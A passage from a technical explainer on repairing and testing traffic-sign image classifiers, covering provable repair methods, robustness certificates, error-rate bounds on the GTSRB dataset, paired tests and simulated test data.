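*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* turns such a list of inequalities into a linear program, in which a solver minimises a linear quantity under linear conditions. This is difficult because a network's output does not depend linearly on its parameters. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Changing a parameter alters the size of the signals and can also switch later units on or off, so its effect on the output is hard to calculate.

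The method separates these effects by making two copies of the network. One copy stays fixed and determines which units are on. The other calculates the output using that on-off pattern. If the repair changes only one layer of the second copy, the scores for a given image depend exactly linearly on the changes.

Suppose the repair can change two parameters by Δ₁ and Δ₂. For a misread stop sign, the score for "stop" minus the score for "priority road" might be

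−0.6 + 0.5Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ ≥ 0.

The smallest repair, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, is Δ₂ = 0.3. If the developers also want a priority-road sign to stay correctly classified, they might have to add the condition 0.2 − Δ₂ ≥ 0, which Δ₂ = 0.3 violates. The solver would then choose Δ₁ = 0.4 and Δ₂ = 0.2. Real repairs involve thousands of parameters and conditions, but the solver still either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer or proves that no change to that layer can meet all the conditions.

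A linear program requires every condition to hold, so it cannot express "at least one of these". The third row of the table, "never priority road", therefore cannot be used in its original form. Developers have to decide in advance which class should score higher than "priority road" in each picture. For stop signs, the obvious choice is "stop", which makes the third requirement the same as the second.

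*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* tested its method on a nine-class network that correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs but only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult ones. After the repair, the network classified all 752 correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points with the best choice of layer. Standard retraining on the same 752 photographs also corrected every error, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. For two of the ten layers, the solver proved that no repair existed. The difficult photographs had no common feature, so the experiment did not test whether the repair helped with similar new ones.

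The method can also cover simple regions of inputs. A ReLU network splits such a region into pieces on which its scores are linear, so an inequality on the scores that holds at the corners of a piece holds everywhere inside it. In an experiment on handwritten digits, each region was a line from a clear picture to a foggy version of it, so the guarantee covered every intermediate amount of fog. The experiment used 100 lines, which produced 16,024 conditions at corners.

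Repairing one layer raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on clear digits by 2.4 points. Retraining with well-chosen settings did better on the foggy digits than this guaranteed repair, reaching 79.5%, but lowered accuracy on clear digits by 3.2 points. Other settings lowered it by more than 30 points, and retraining never guaranteed anything about the rest of a line.

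### Retraining followed by a proof

A penalty in the loss can express "never priority road" directly. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, translate a requirement into a function that is negative whenever the network violates it. For the stop sign, this would be the highest score among all other classes minus the score for "priority road":

f(x) = max s_j(x) − s_priority(x), with j running over all classes except "priority road".

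SpecRepair searches the region for images that make f(x) as low as possible. It then retrains the network with the original loss plus a penalty of μ · max(0, −f(x)) for each violating image it finds. The penalty is zero once the network meets the requirement for that image. While a violation remains, SpecRepair doubles μ and trains again.

When the search finds no more violations, a separate program called a verifier tries to prove that the whole region contains none. If it finds a violation, the repair continues. It can also fail to reach an answer. The guarantee comes from the verifier's proof, since the weight μ only guides the training.

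In the image tests, the repaired network had to predict the correct class throughout a region with ε = 0.03 around one image. SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 cases with handwritten digits, and the median accuracy after repair was 96.0%, compared with 97.8% before. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 88 of 100 cases. Guaranteeing several regions at once was harder, and with 25 digits per repair, SpecRepair succeeded in three of four attempts and exceeded the time limit in the other.

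Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested the weaker form, which forbids one output, only on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. These networks receive five numbers, including the distance and speed of another aircraft, and recommend a turn or no action. The main requirement tested was that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which in this system marks the least recommended option. Of the 36 aircraft cases, 33 used this requirement. SpecRepair succeeded in 28 of those 33 and in none of the other three.

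### Repairing traffic-sign networks in 2025

Ma and colleagues tested their method, ProRepair, on German traffic signs. Previous provable methods mostly change the last few layers, which turn features of the picture into a class. These layers handle every picture, so changing them a lot can make many correct answers wrong. ProRepair leaves them unchanged and modifies the earlier layers, which extract the features.

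For each misclassified image, the method searches for a small box of feature values that the later layers are guaranteed to classify correctly. It then trains the earlier layers until the image's features fall inside this box or the network gives the required output.

The researchers used networks with backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a pattern to some training pictures so that the network misreads any later picture that contains it. ProRepair and the 2021 linear-programming method each corrected all 50 of the misread signs they received. The table shows accuracy on ordinary signs, then accuracy on other signs with the pattern.

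| Backdoor | Before repair | 2021 method | ProRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNA2O | 98.6% / 7.4% | 84.6% / 23.0% | 98.6% / 98.4% |
| Blend | 98.5% / 1.2% | 62.0% / 9.8% | 97.2% / 89.8% |
| TrojanNN | 98.9% / 0.5% | 64.4% / 9.2% | 97.6% / 91.9% |

The 2021 method met its guarantee but produced networks that were unusable in a car. It also took more than five hours per repair, while ProRepair took less than two seconds. But ProRepair's guarantee covers only the 50 listed pictures. After the TrojanNN repair, the network still misread about 8% of the other signs with the pattern. Backdoor errors are unusually uniform because one pattern causes all of them. Misread stop signs with different kinds of dirt, damage and lighting may have less in common, so repairing 50 of them may help less with others.

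REASSURE, another provable method, shows that a guarantee can bring little improvement beyond the listed pictures. In Ma and colleagues' tests on distorted digits, it corrected every listed picture and left accuracy on normal digits unchanged, but hardly improved results on other distorted digits. It adds a separate patch for each listed picture, much like a lookup table.

To repair a region of inputs, ProRepair finds the image that seems to violate the requirement most, repairs it and checks the whole region. If the check fails, it splits the region in half and repeats the process on each half. In the image tests, only some of the pixel values could vary. APRNN, the best earlier method, has to check every corner of the region, so on handwritten digits it could handle at most 16 varying values, which already produce 65,536 corners. On traffic signs, APRNN lowered accuracy by 8.7% with only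 nine varying values. ProRepair lowered it by about 2% and completed its traffic-sign repairs within three seconds.

Ma and colleagues report that ProRepair can handle 18 times as many dimensions as earlier methods. If that means 18 × 16 = 288 values, it is still less than a tenth of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 pixel colour picture. Their most striking result is in aircraft collision avoidance, where ProRepair succeeded in all 36 repairs and APRNN succeeded in eight.

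### Robustness certificates weighted by cost

A robustness certificate proves that no change to an image within a given limit can make the network's output wrong. Ordinary certificates treat all wrong outputs alike, but Zhang and Evans (2019), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, weighted them with a cost matrix. They adapted a training method to reduce a provable upper bound on the errors this matrix penalizes that an attacker can cause, and tested it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

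The certified rate can be much higher when the guarantee covers only one chosen error. Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 stop signs and proves for 700 of them that no small change to the image can produce any wrong output. It might prove for 940 of them that no small change can produce "priority road", the error that matters most. The certified rate would then be 70% for all errors and 94% for that one.

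Newer work applies the same idea to randomised smoothing, which also works for large networks. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and outputs the most frequent class. Let p_win be the share of copies that get the winning class, p_j the share that get class j, and σ the strength of the noise. No change to the picture smaller than

R_j = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_win) − Φ⁻¹(p_j)]

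can make j the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

Suppose 80% of the noisy copies of a stop sign at σ = 0.5 are classified as "stop", 15% as "speed limit 30" and 5% as "priority road". The ordinary certificate uses the runner-up, "speed limit 30", and has a radius of 0.47. The certificate against "priority road" has a radius of 0.62, about a third larger. In practice, the system estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, so each certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

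Both radii are small. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a change of √3, or about 1.73, so even the larger certificate does not cover it, let alone a sticker. The larger certificate covers faint changes, such as a shift of about 3 brightness levels out of 255 in every value of a 32 × 32 picture.

### No formula covers all pictures of stop signs

All these guarantees depend on a precise description of the inputs. For the aircraft networks, a few limits on distance and speed describe every situation in which the other aircraft is distant and slow. A proof for this region therefore covers the whole safety requirement for the network.

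No known set of limits on pixel values includes all pictures of stop signs, including signs that are faded, tilted, half covered by snow or lit by a low sun, while excluding other signs. Someone who had such a formula could use it to recognise stop signs without the network. Developers therefore have to start from pictures they already have and extend the guarantee to small regions around them. Moving a sign sideways by even one pixel can take the picture out of its region, because the values along the edge of the sign change by much more than 0.03.

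A certificate also does not establish the error rate on the road. If developers prove that the network correctly classifies 10,000 stop-sign pictures and all small changes to them, they still do not know how often a car will meet a stop sign that the proof does not cover. They can estimate this by drawing new pictures at random and counting how many the verifier can certify, but the estimate has the usual sampling error. Formal guarantees are most useful for known failures that must not return, such as a particular sign that a test car has misclassified.

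### A comparison of sixteen repair methods

Most of the results above come from researchers testing their own methods. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, December 2025) compares 16 methods under uniform conditions. The team had collected 36 but excluded 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them, and one because it was too old.

The methods fall into three groups. Model-level methods retrain the whole network, usually with added or selected images. Layer-level methods, including REASSURE, change specific layers or the network's structure. Neuron-level methods, including Arachne, NeuRecover and DistrRep, change a few parameters.

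Model-level methods were best at both correcting errors and raising accuracy. Neuron-level methods corrected more errors than layer-level ones but improved accuracy less. All methods worked better on small networks than on large ones. No method combined the best repair with higher accuracy while also preserving robustness, fairness and backward compatibility, which You and colleagues measure by the break rate.

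They also cite an interview study in which practitioners gave two reasons for not using repair methods. The practitioners doubted the published results, since some researchers had used part of the test set for the repair itself, and they feared that repair would damage other properties of the network. The comparison supports the fear of side effects.

The ranking is a good reason to try retraining first, but it counts every misclassification equally. You et al. suggest post-processing as a promising way to limit side effects. Like the expected-cost rule, it adjusts a network's outputs and leaves its parameters unchanged.

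## Testing a stop-sign requirement on a public dataset

However developers repair a network, they still have to test whether it meets the requirement. Suppose the network may misread at most 1% of stop signs. This limit is far looser than the one in five million from the hazard analysis, but it is still hard to verify with GTSRB, the public dataset of German traffic signs used in many of the experiments above.

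### Nine stop signs with thirty pictures each

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012) how they built the dataset. They filmed about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany in March, October and November 2010. They captured between about 5 and 250 pictures of each sign as they drove past. They discarded signs with fewer than 30 pictures and kept 30 evenly spaced pictures of each remaining sign. This left 51,840 pictures in 43 classes, with 12,630 of the pictures in the test set. All pictures of one physical sign are in the same set, so the test signs do not appear in the training data.

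The paper shows class sizes only in a chart, but a hobby project listed on Ecosyste.ms reports 270 stop-sign pictures in the test set. At 30 pictures per sign, that is only nine physical stop signs.

The remaining signs are probably also easier to classify than average. Discarding signs with few pictures removes those that came into view late, for example from behind a parked lorry. The dataset has no pictures taken at night.

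### What an error-free test shows

If a network misreads a share p of all stop signs, the probability that it makes no error on n independent pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If the error rate were any higher, the chance of an error-free test would have been below 5%. Solving for n gives the number of error-free pictures needed for each limit.

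| Limit | Error-free pictures needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in five million | About 15 million |

With 270 pictures, the bound is 1.1% even if the network makes no errors and all the pictures count as independent, so a test on GTSRB can't quite meet the 1% limit. The share of stop signs that the hobby project's network classified correctly rounds to 100%, so it made at most one error. One error would raise the bound to about 1.7%.

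Requiring zero errors on 299 pictures also rejects many good networks. A network that misreads 0.5% of stop signs, half the permitted rate, passes only 22% of the time. Developers can make the test fairer by allowing one error in 473 pictures or two in 628, which gives the same confidence in the 1% limit. They have to choose the rule before the test, because someone who keeps adding pictures until the network passes will eventually accept some bad networks by luck.

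### Repeated pictures of the same sign

Like the successive camera pictures in the hazard analysis, the 30 pictures of one sign are not independent. How much this weakens the bound depends on how errors cluster.

| Assumption about errors | Upper bound after 270 error-free pictures |
|---|---|
| Independent in every picture | 1.1% |
| Half the pictures of a difficult sign, none of the others | 14% |
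| All 30 pictures of a difficult sign, none of the others | 28% |

The last row is the bound for nine independent trials. The middle row is half of that, because the network would misread only half the pictures of each difficult sign.

The best system in Stallkamp and colleagues' comparison made errors much like those in the middle row. It misclassified about 68 of the 12,630 test pictures, and a single priority-road sign accounted for more than 15% of those errors. It misread about half of the pictures of that sign, in which overexposure had mostly washed out the yellow centre. One sign is not enough evidence to choose between the rows, but it makes the 1.1% bound hard to defend.

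A safety requirement usually concerns signs that the car passes, so it is natural to count physical signs rather than pictures. Establishing a 1% limit this way would take 299 different stop signs, all read correctly in time. GTSRB's test set has only 421 signs of all kinds, and its makers shuffled the pictures, so testers would have to identify by eye which ones show the same sign. An overview by Ertler and colleagues marks the datasets in which every annotated sign is a different physical sign, so that the number of pictures is also the number of signs.

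### Many limits at once

The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page offers a free program that lists the misclassified pictures for any cell, row or column of the confusion matrix. Testers can use it to check all 1,806 failure types.

Each test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing a network that exceeds the limit. If a network misreads slightly more than 1% of every class, the chance that at least one of the 43 classes passes by luck is 1 − 0.95⁴³, or 89%. With 1,806 limits, up to 90 could pass by luck on average.

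This does not matter if developers accept a network only when it passes every test, because a network that exceeds a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. They need a correction if they report which limits the network meets, or pick out the results that look good. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the number of error-free pictures needed per class.

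| Number of limits | Error-free pictures per class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 3 | 408 |
| 42 (one true class) | 670 |
| 1,806 | 1,045 |

Correcting for 1,806 limits multiplies the required number of pictures by only 3.5, whereas counting signs instead of pictures can multiply it by 30. But many classes are too small for even one test. The 20 km/h speed-limit class has only 60 test pictures, presumably of two signs.

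Requiring every test to pass has the opposite problem, because good networks almost always fail. A network that misreads only 0.1% of every class would make about 13 errors on 43 sets of 299 pictures. Its chance of making none is less than one in 300,000.

Grouping failure types helps with both problems. If a network makes no error on 299 independent stop signs, the sum of all 42 error rates in that row is below 1% with 95% confidence. Each of the 42 rates is then also below 1%, without any correction. Developers can also leave harmless confusions out of the groups, so that these don't cause a good network to fail the test. The severity levels in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* cover every pair of GTSRB classes and could define the groups, once someone has checked the doubtful ratings.

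Groups that combine several true classes need more care. In that study, EfficientNetB0 made 17 errors of the highest severity on 6,315 pictures, which gives an upper bound of 0.40% on the error rate if the pictures are independent. About 135 of those pictures would have shown stop signs. If all 17 errors had been on stop signs, the network would have misread 13% of them with the same pooled rate. Stop signs therefore need their own group, for example all misreadings that would make the car drive on. Developers also have to define the groups before they see the results, or they could split and merge them until every group meets its limit.

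### A paired test before and after repair

To find out whether a repair worked, developers should run the original and repaired networks on the same pictures. The comparison then depends only on the pictures for which the two networks give different outputs. The table below shows invented results for 1,000 stop signs and 1,000 priority-road signs, with one picture per sign.

| Failure type | Errors before | Removed | Added | Errors after |
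|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop read as priority road | 14 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Stop read as speed limit 30 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Priority road read as stop | 5 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Suppose that, of the 12 stop signs in the first row that the network no longer reads as "priority road", it now reads nine correctly and three as "speed limit 30". Those three count as removed errors, but the network still misreads them and the car may still drive on. Developers therefore have to record the new output for every picture whose output changed, as well as the number of errors removed.

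McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a change. If the repair had no real effect on a failure type, each changed picture would be equally likely to add or remove an error. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then be 1.3%, compared with less than 0.01% for 15 to 0 and 38% for 4 to 1. The first two probabilities are below the Bonferroni threshold for three tests, 1.7%, so the repair reduced the dangerous error but also made unnecessary stops more common. There is no clear evidence that it changed how often stop signs were read as speed limits.

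Across all stop signs, the repair corrected 10 pictures and caused 3 new errors. A split at least that uneven would have a 9% probability if the repair had no real effect, so the evidence shows an effect on one failure type but not on the class as a whole. Even a significant improvement does not show that the network meets an error limit, which requires an upper bound on the error rate. Four errors in 1,000 give a bound of 0.91%, just within a 1% limit.

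McNemar's test also assumes that the pictures are independent. Stallkamp and colleagues used it to compare their best system, which was 99.46% accurate, with their best human, who was 99.22% accurate, and found a significant difference (p = 0.014). But the gap of 0.24 percentage points is about 30 test pictures, as many as the dataset has of a single physical sign, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

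When testers count signs, a two-sided test can reach the usual 5% level only if the results for at least six signs change, all in the same direction. GTSRB has nine stop signs, and a good network rarely misreads any of them. Tokui and colleagues understandably left traffic signs out of their test of single failure types.

### Keeping the final test pictures separate

A test is convincing only if its pictures played no part in the repair, including the choice of settings. Suppose developers try 20 unrelated networks that each misread 1% of stop signs, and test all of them on the same 299 independent pictures. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. The effect is smaller for versions of the same network, because they make similar errors. Developers should still compare versions on one set of pictures, then test only the final version, once, on another set.

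Testers also have to divide the pictures by physical sign. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) split its large traffic-sign collection into training and test sets at random, but kept all images of the same sign together. Without this rule, a repaired model could learn the scratches on one stop sign from 15 pictures and then appear to generalise when tested on the other 15 pictures of that sign.

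GTSRB's original split follows the same rule, but researchers break it if they divide the test set again at random. A sign with 30 pictures will almost certainly have some in both halves. This affects the voting experiment by Gao and colleagues, who divided the test set this way, and probably Sohn and colleagues' repairs of individual confusions. All 25 pictures in their slippery-road repair could show the same physical sign.

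A car maker could avoid this by repairing the network with signs from some towns and testing it on signs from others. That would also show whether the repair depends on local features such as the background or the type of pole.

### Predicting likely confusions from training pictures

When a test finds no errors in a cell, the confusion may be very unlikely, or the test pictures may not have triggered it. *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, 2021) offers a way to rank such cells.

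They trained a network on 8,880 GTSRB pictures and recorded its raw scores for the training pictures of each class. They described each class by the average μ of these scores and the covariance matrix Σ, which captures how the scores vary together. The distance between two classes a and b is then

d(a,b) = ⅛ (μ_a − μ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_a − μ_b) + ½ ln(|Σ| / √(|Σ_a| · |Σ_b|)),

where Σ without an index is the average of the two matrices. The distance is small when the network gives both classes similar scores. Dividing it by the largest distance between any two classes and subtracting the result from 1 gives the network's vulnerability to that confusion. The researchers ranked the top quarter of the 1,806 ordered pairs as high, the bottom quarter as low and the rest as moderate.

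On 10,000 test pictures, the network made 388 errors: 284 in the high group, 103 in the moderate group and one in the low group. An even spread over the pairs would put about 97 errors in each quarter. The pattern was similar when the researchers blurred the pictures or changed their contrast or brightness. With added noise, the low group had 27 of 788 errors, so a low rank does not guarantee that a confusion will stay rare in bad conditions.

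Agarwal and colleagues also found that errors in the high group are harder to catch. They added networks that separately recognise a sign's shape, colour and type, and the system gave no answer if these disagreed with the main network. This caught the single low-ranked error, 97 of the 103 moderate ones and 225 of the 284 high-ranked ones. The error rate among the remaining answers fell from 3.88% to 0.69%, but the system also withheld about 238 correct answers.

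For the stop-sign requirement, the ranking can show which confusions need more pictures. If "priority road" is in the high group for stop signs, a few hundred error-free pictures are less reassuring than they would be for a confusion in the low group. The ranking does not replace the bound, since it gives no error rate. It also treats both directions of a confusion alike, so it does not show whether the network is more likely to miss a stop sign or to detect one that is not there. Because it describes typical pictures of a class, it may not account for an unusual-looking stop sign.

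### Searching for conditions that the test set lacks

A deliberate search for weak spots is more likely to turn up an unusual stop sign. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes such a search, based on measures of data quality. Developers first check the test set against one measure, such as whether it covers all weather conditions. If the set falls short, they add pictures and check whether the network makes more errors on them. They then repeat the process with another measure.

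In the case study, a network initially missed 3.33% of the stop-sign pictures in GTSRB. That equals nine of 270, which fits the hobby project's count. All nine could show the same sign.

| Pictures | Stop signs missed |
|---|---|
| Original GTSRB pictures | 3.33% |
| With artificial snow | 32.6% |
| Synthetic pictures with unfamiliar activation patterns | 98.33% |

An activation pattern records which units in a network respond to a picture. The researchers' software looked for combinations that no test picture had produced and created pictures that produced them. In a separate test, they altered pictures of other signs to make the network output "stop" and succeeded with 25.82% of them. They also added a monitor that rejects pictures with unfamiliar patterns. Among the snowy pictures the monitor let through, the network missed only 7.9% of the stop signs. However, the paper does not report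 how many pictures the monitor rejected, and the car would still need a safe response to those pictures.

The snow result identifies a triggering condition, which the plain test could not do. Developers can combine this result with how often the condition occurs. If snow like this covers signs on 4% of approaches, it alone causes the car to miss 0.04 × 32.6% = 1.3% of stop signs. The network would then exceed a 1% limit even if it never missed a sign in clear weather.

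The 98.33% is much harder to interpret because the software created those pictures to fill gaps, and they may not resemble anything a camera would record. Sahu and Carlan say developers should check whether artificially created failures can occur in the conditions the system is designed for.

Coverage measures also depend on listing the right conditions. In the researchers' second case study, on recognising railway tracks, the test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of listed features. But nobody had listed fog, and when the researchers added artificial fog, the network's score fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

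### Edited and simulated pictures

Sahu and Carlan edited existing pictures because collecting new ones was too much work for a small study, and they leave open whether synthetic test data are sufficient. Edited pictures are useful for finding faults, and they allow a paired comparison because the two versions of a stop sign differ only in the snow. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) used artificial images for the same reason, since a fair comparison of sign designs is hardly possible with real pictures. Some of the proposed Austrian designs also did not yet exist on any road.

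Editing pictures does not add independent signs, however. If developers make ten snowy versions of each of GTSRB's 270 stop-sign pictures, they have 2,700 pictures, and the simple formula gives a bound of 0.11% after an error-free test. The pictures still show only nine signs, so the bound could be as high as 28%.

A simulator can produce thousands of different stop signs, and a bound on the error rate computed from them is valid for signs drawn the same way from the same simulator. Whether the bound also holds on the road depends on what the simulator leaves out. Suppose 2% of real approaches to a stop sign involve something the simulator never produces, such as a sticker or ice on the sign, and the network misreads all of those signs. The real error rate is then at least 2%, even if the network reads a million simulated signs correctly.

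Developers can find out how much a simulator leaves out only by comparing it with real pictures. Lopes da Silva and Fernandes (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Real and Synthetic Traffic Sign Repositories*, made such a comparison for training data, using real test pictures from Germany, Belgium and Croatia. Real test pictures reveal when a network trained on artificial signs does badly on real ones, which artificial test pictures can't do. A car maker could therefore use simulated snow to find out which stop signs are difficult, then photograph a few hundred different real stop signs covered in snow to measure how often the network misses them.
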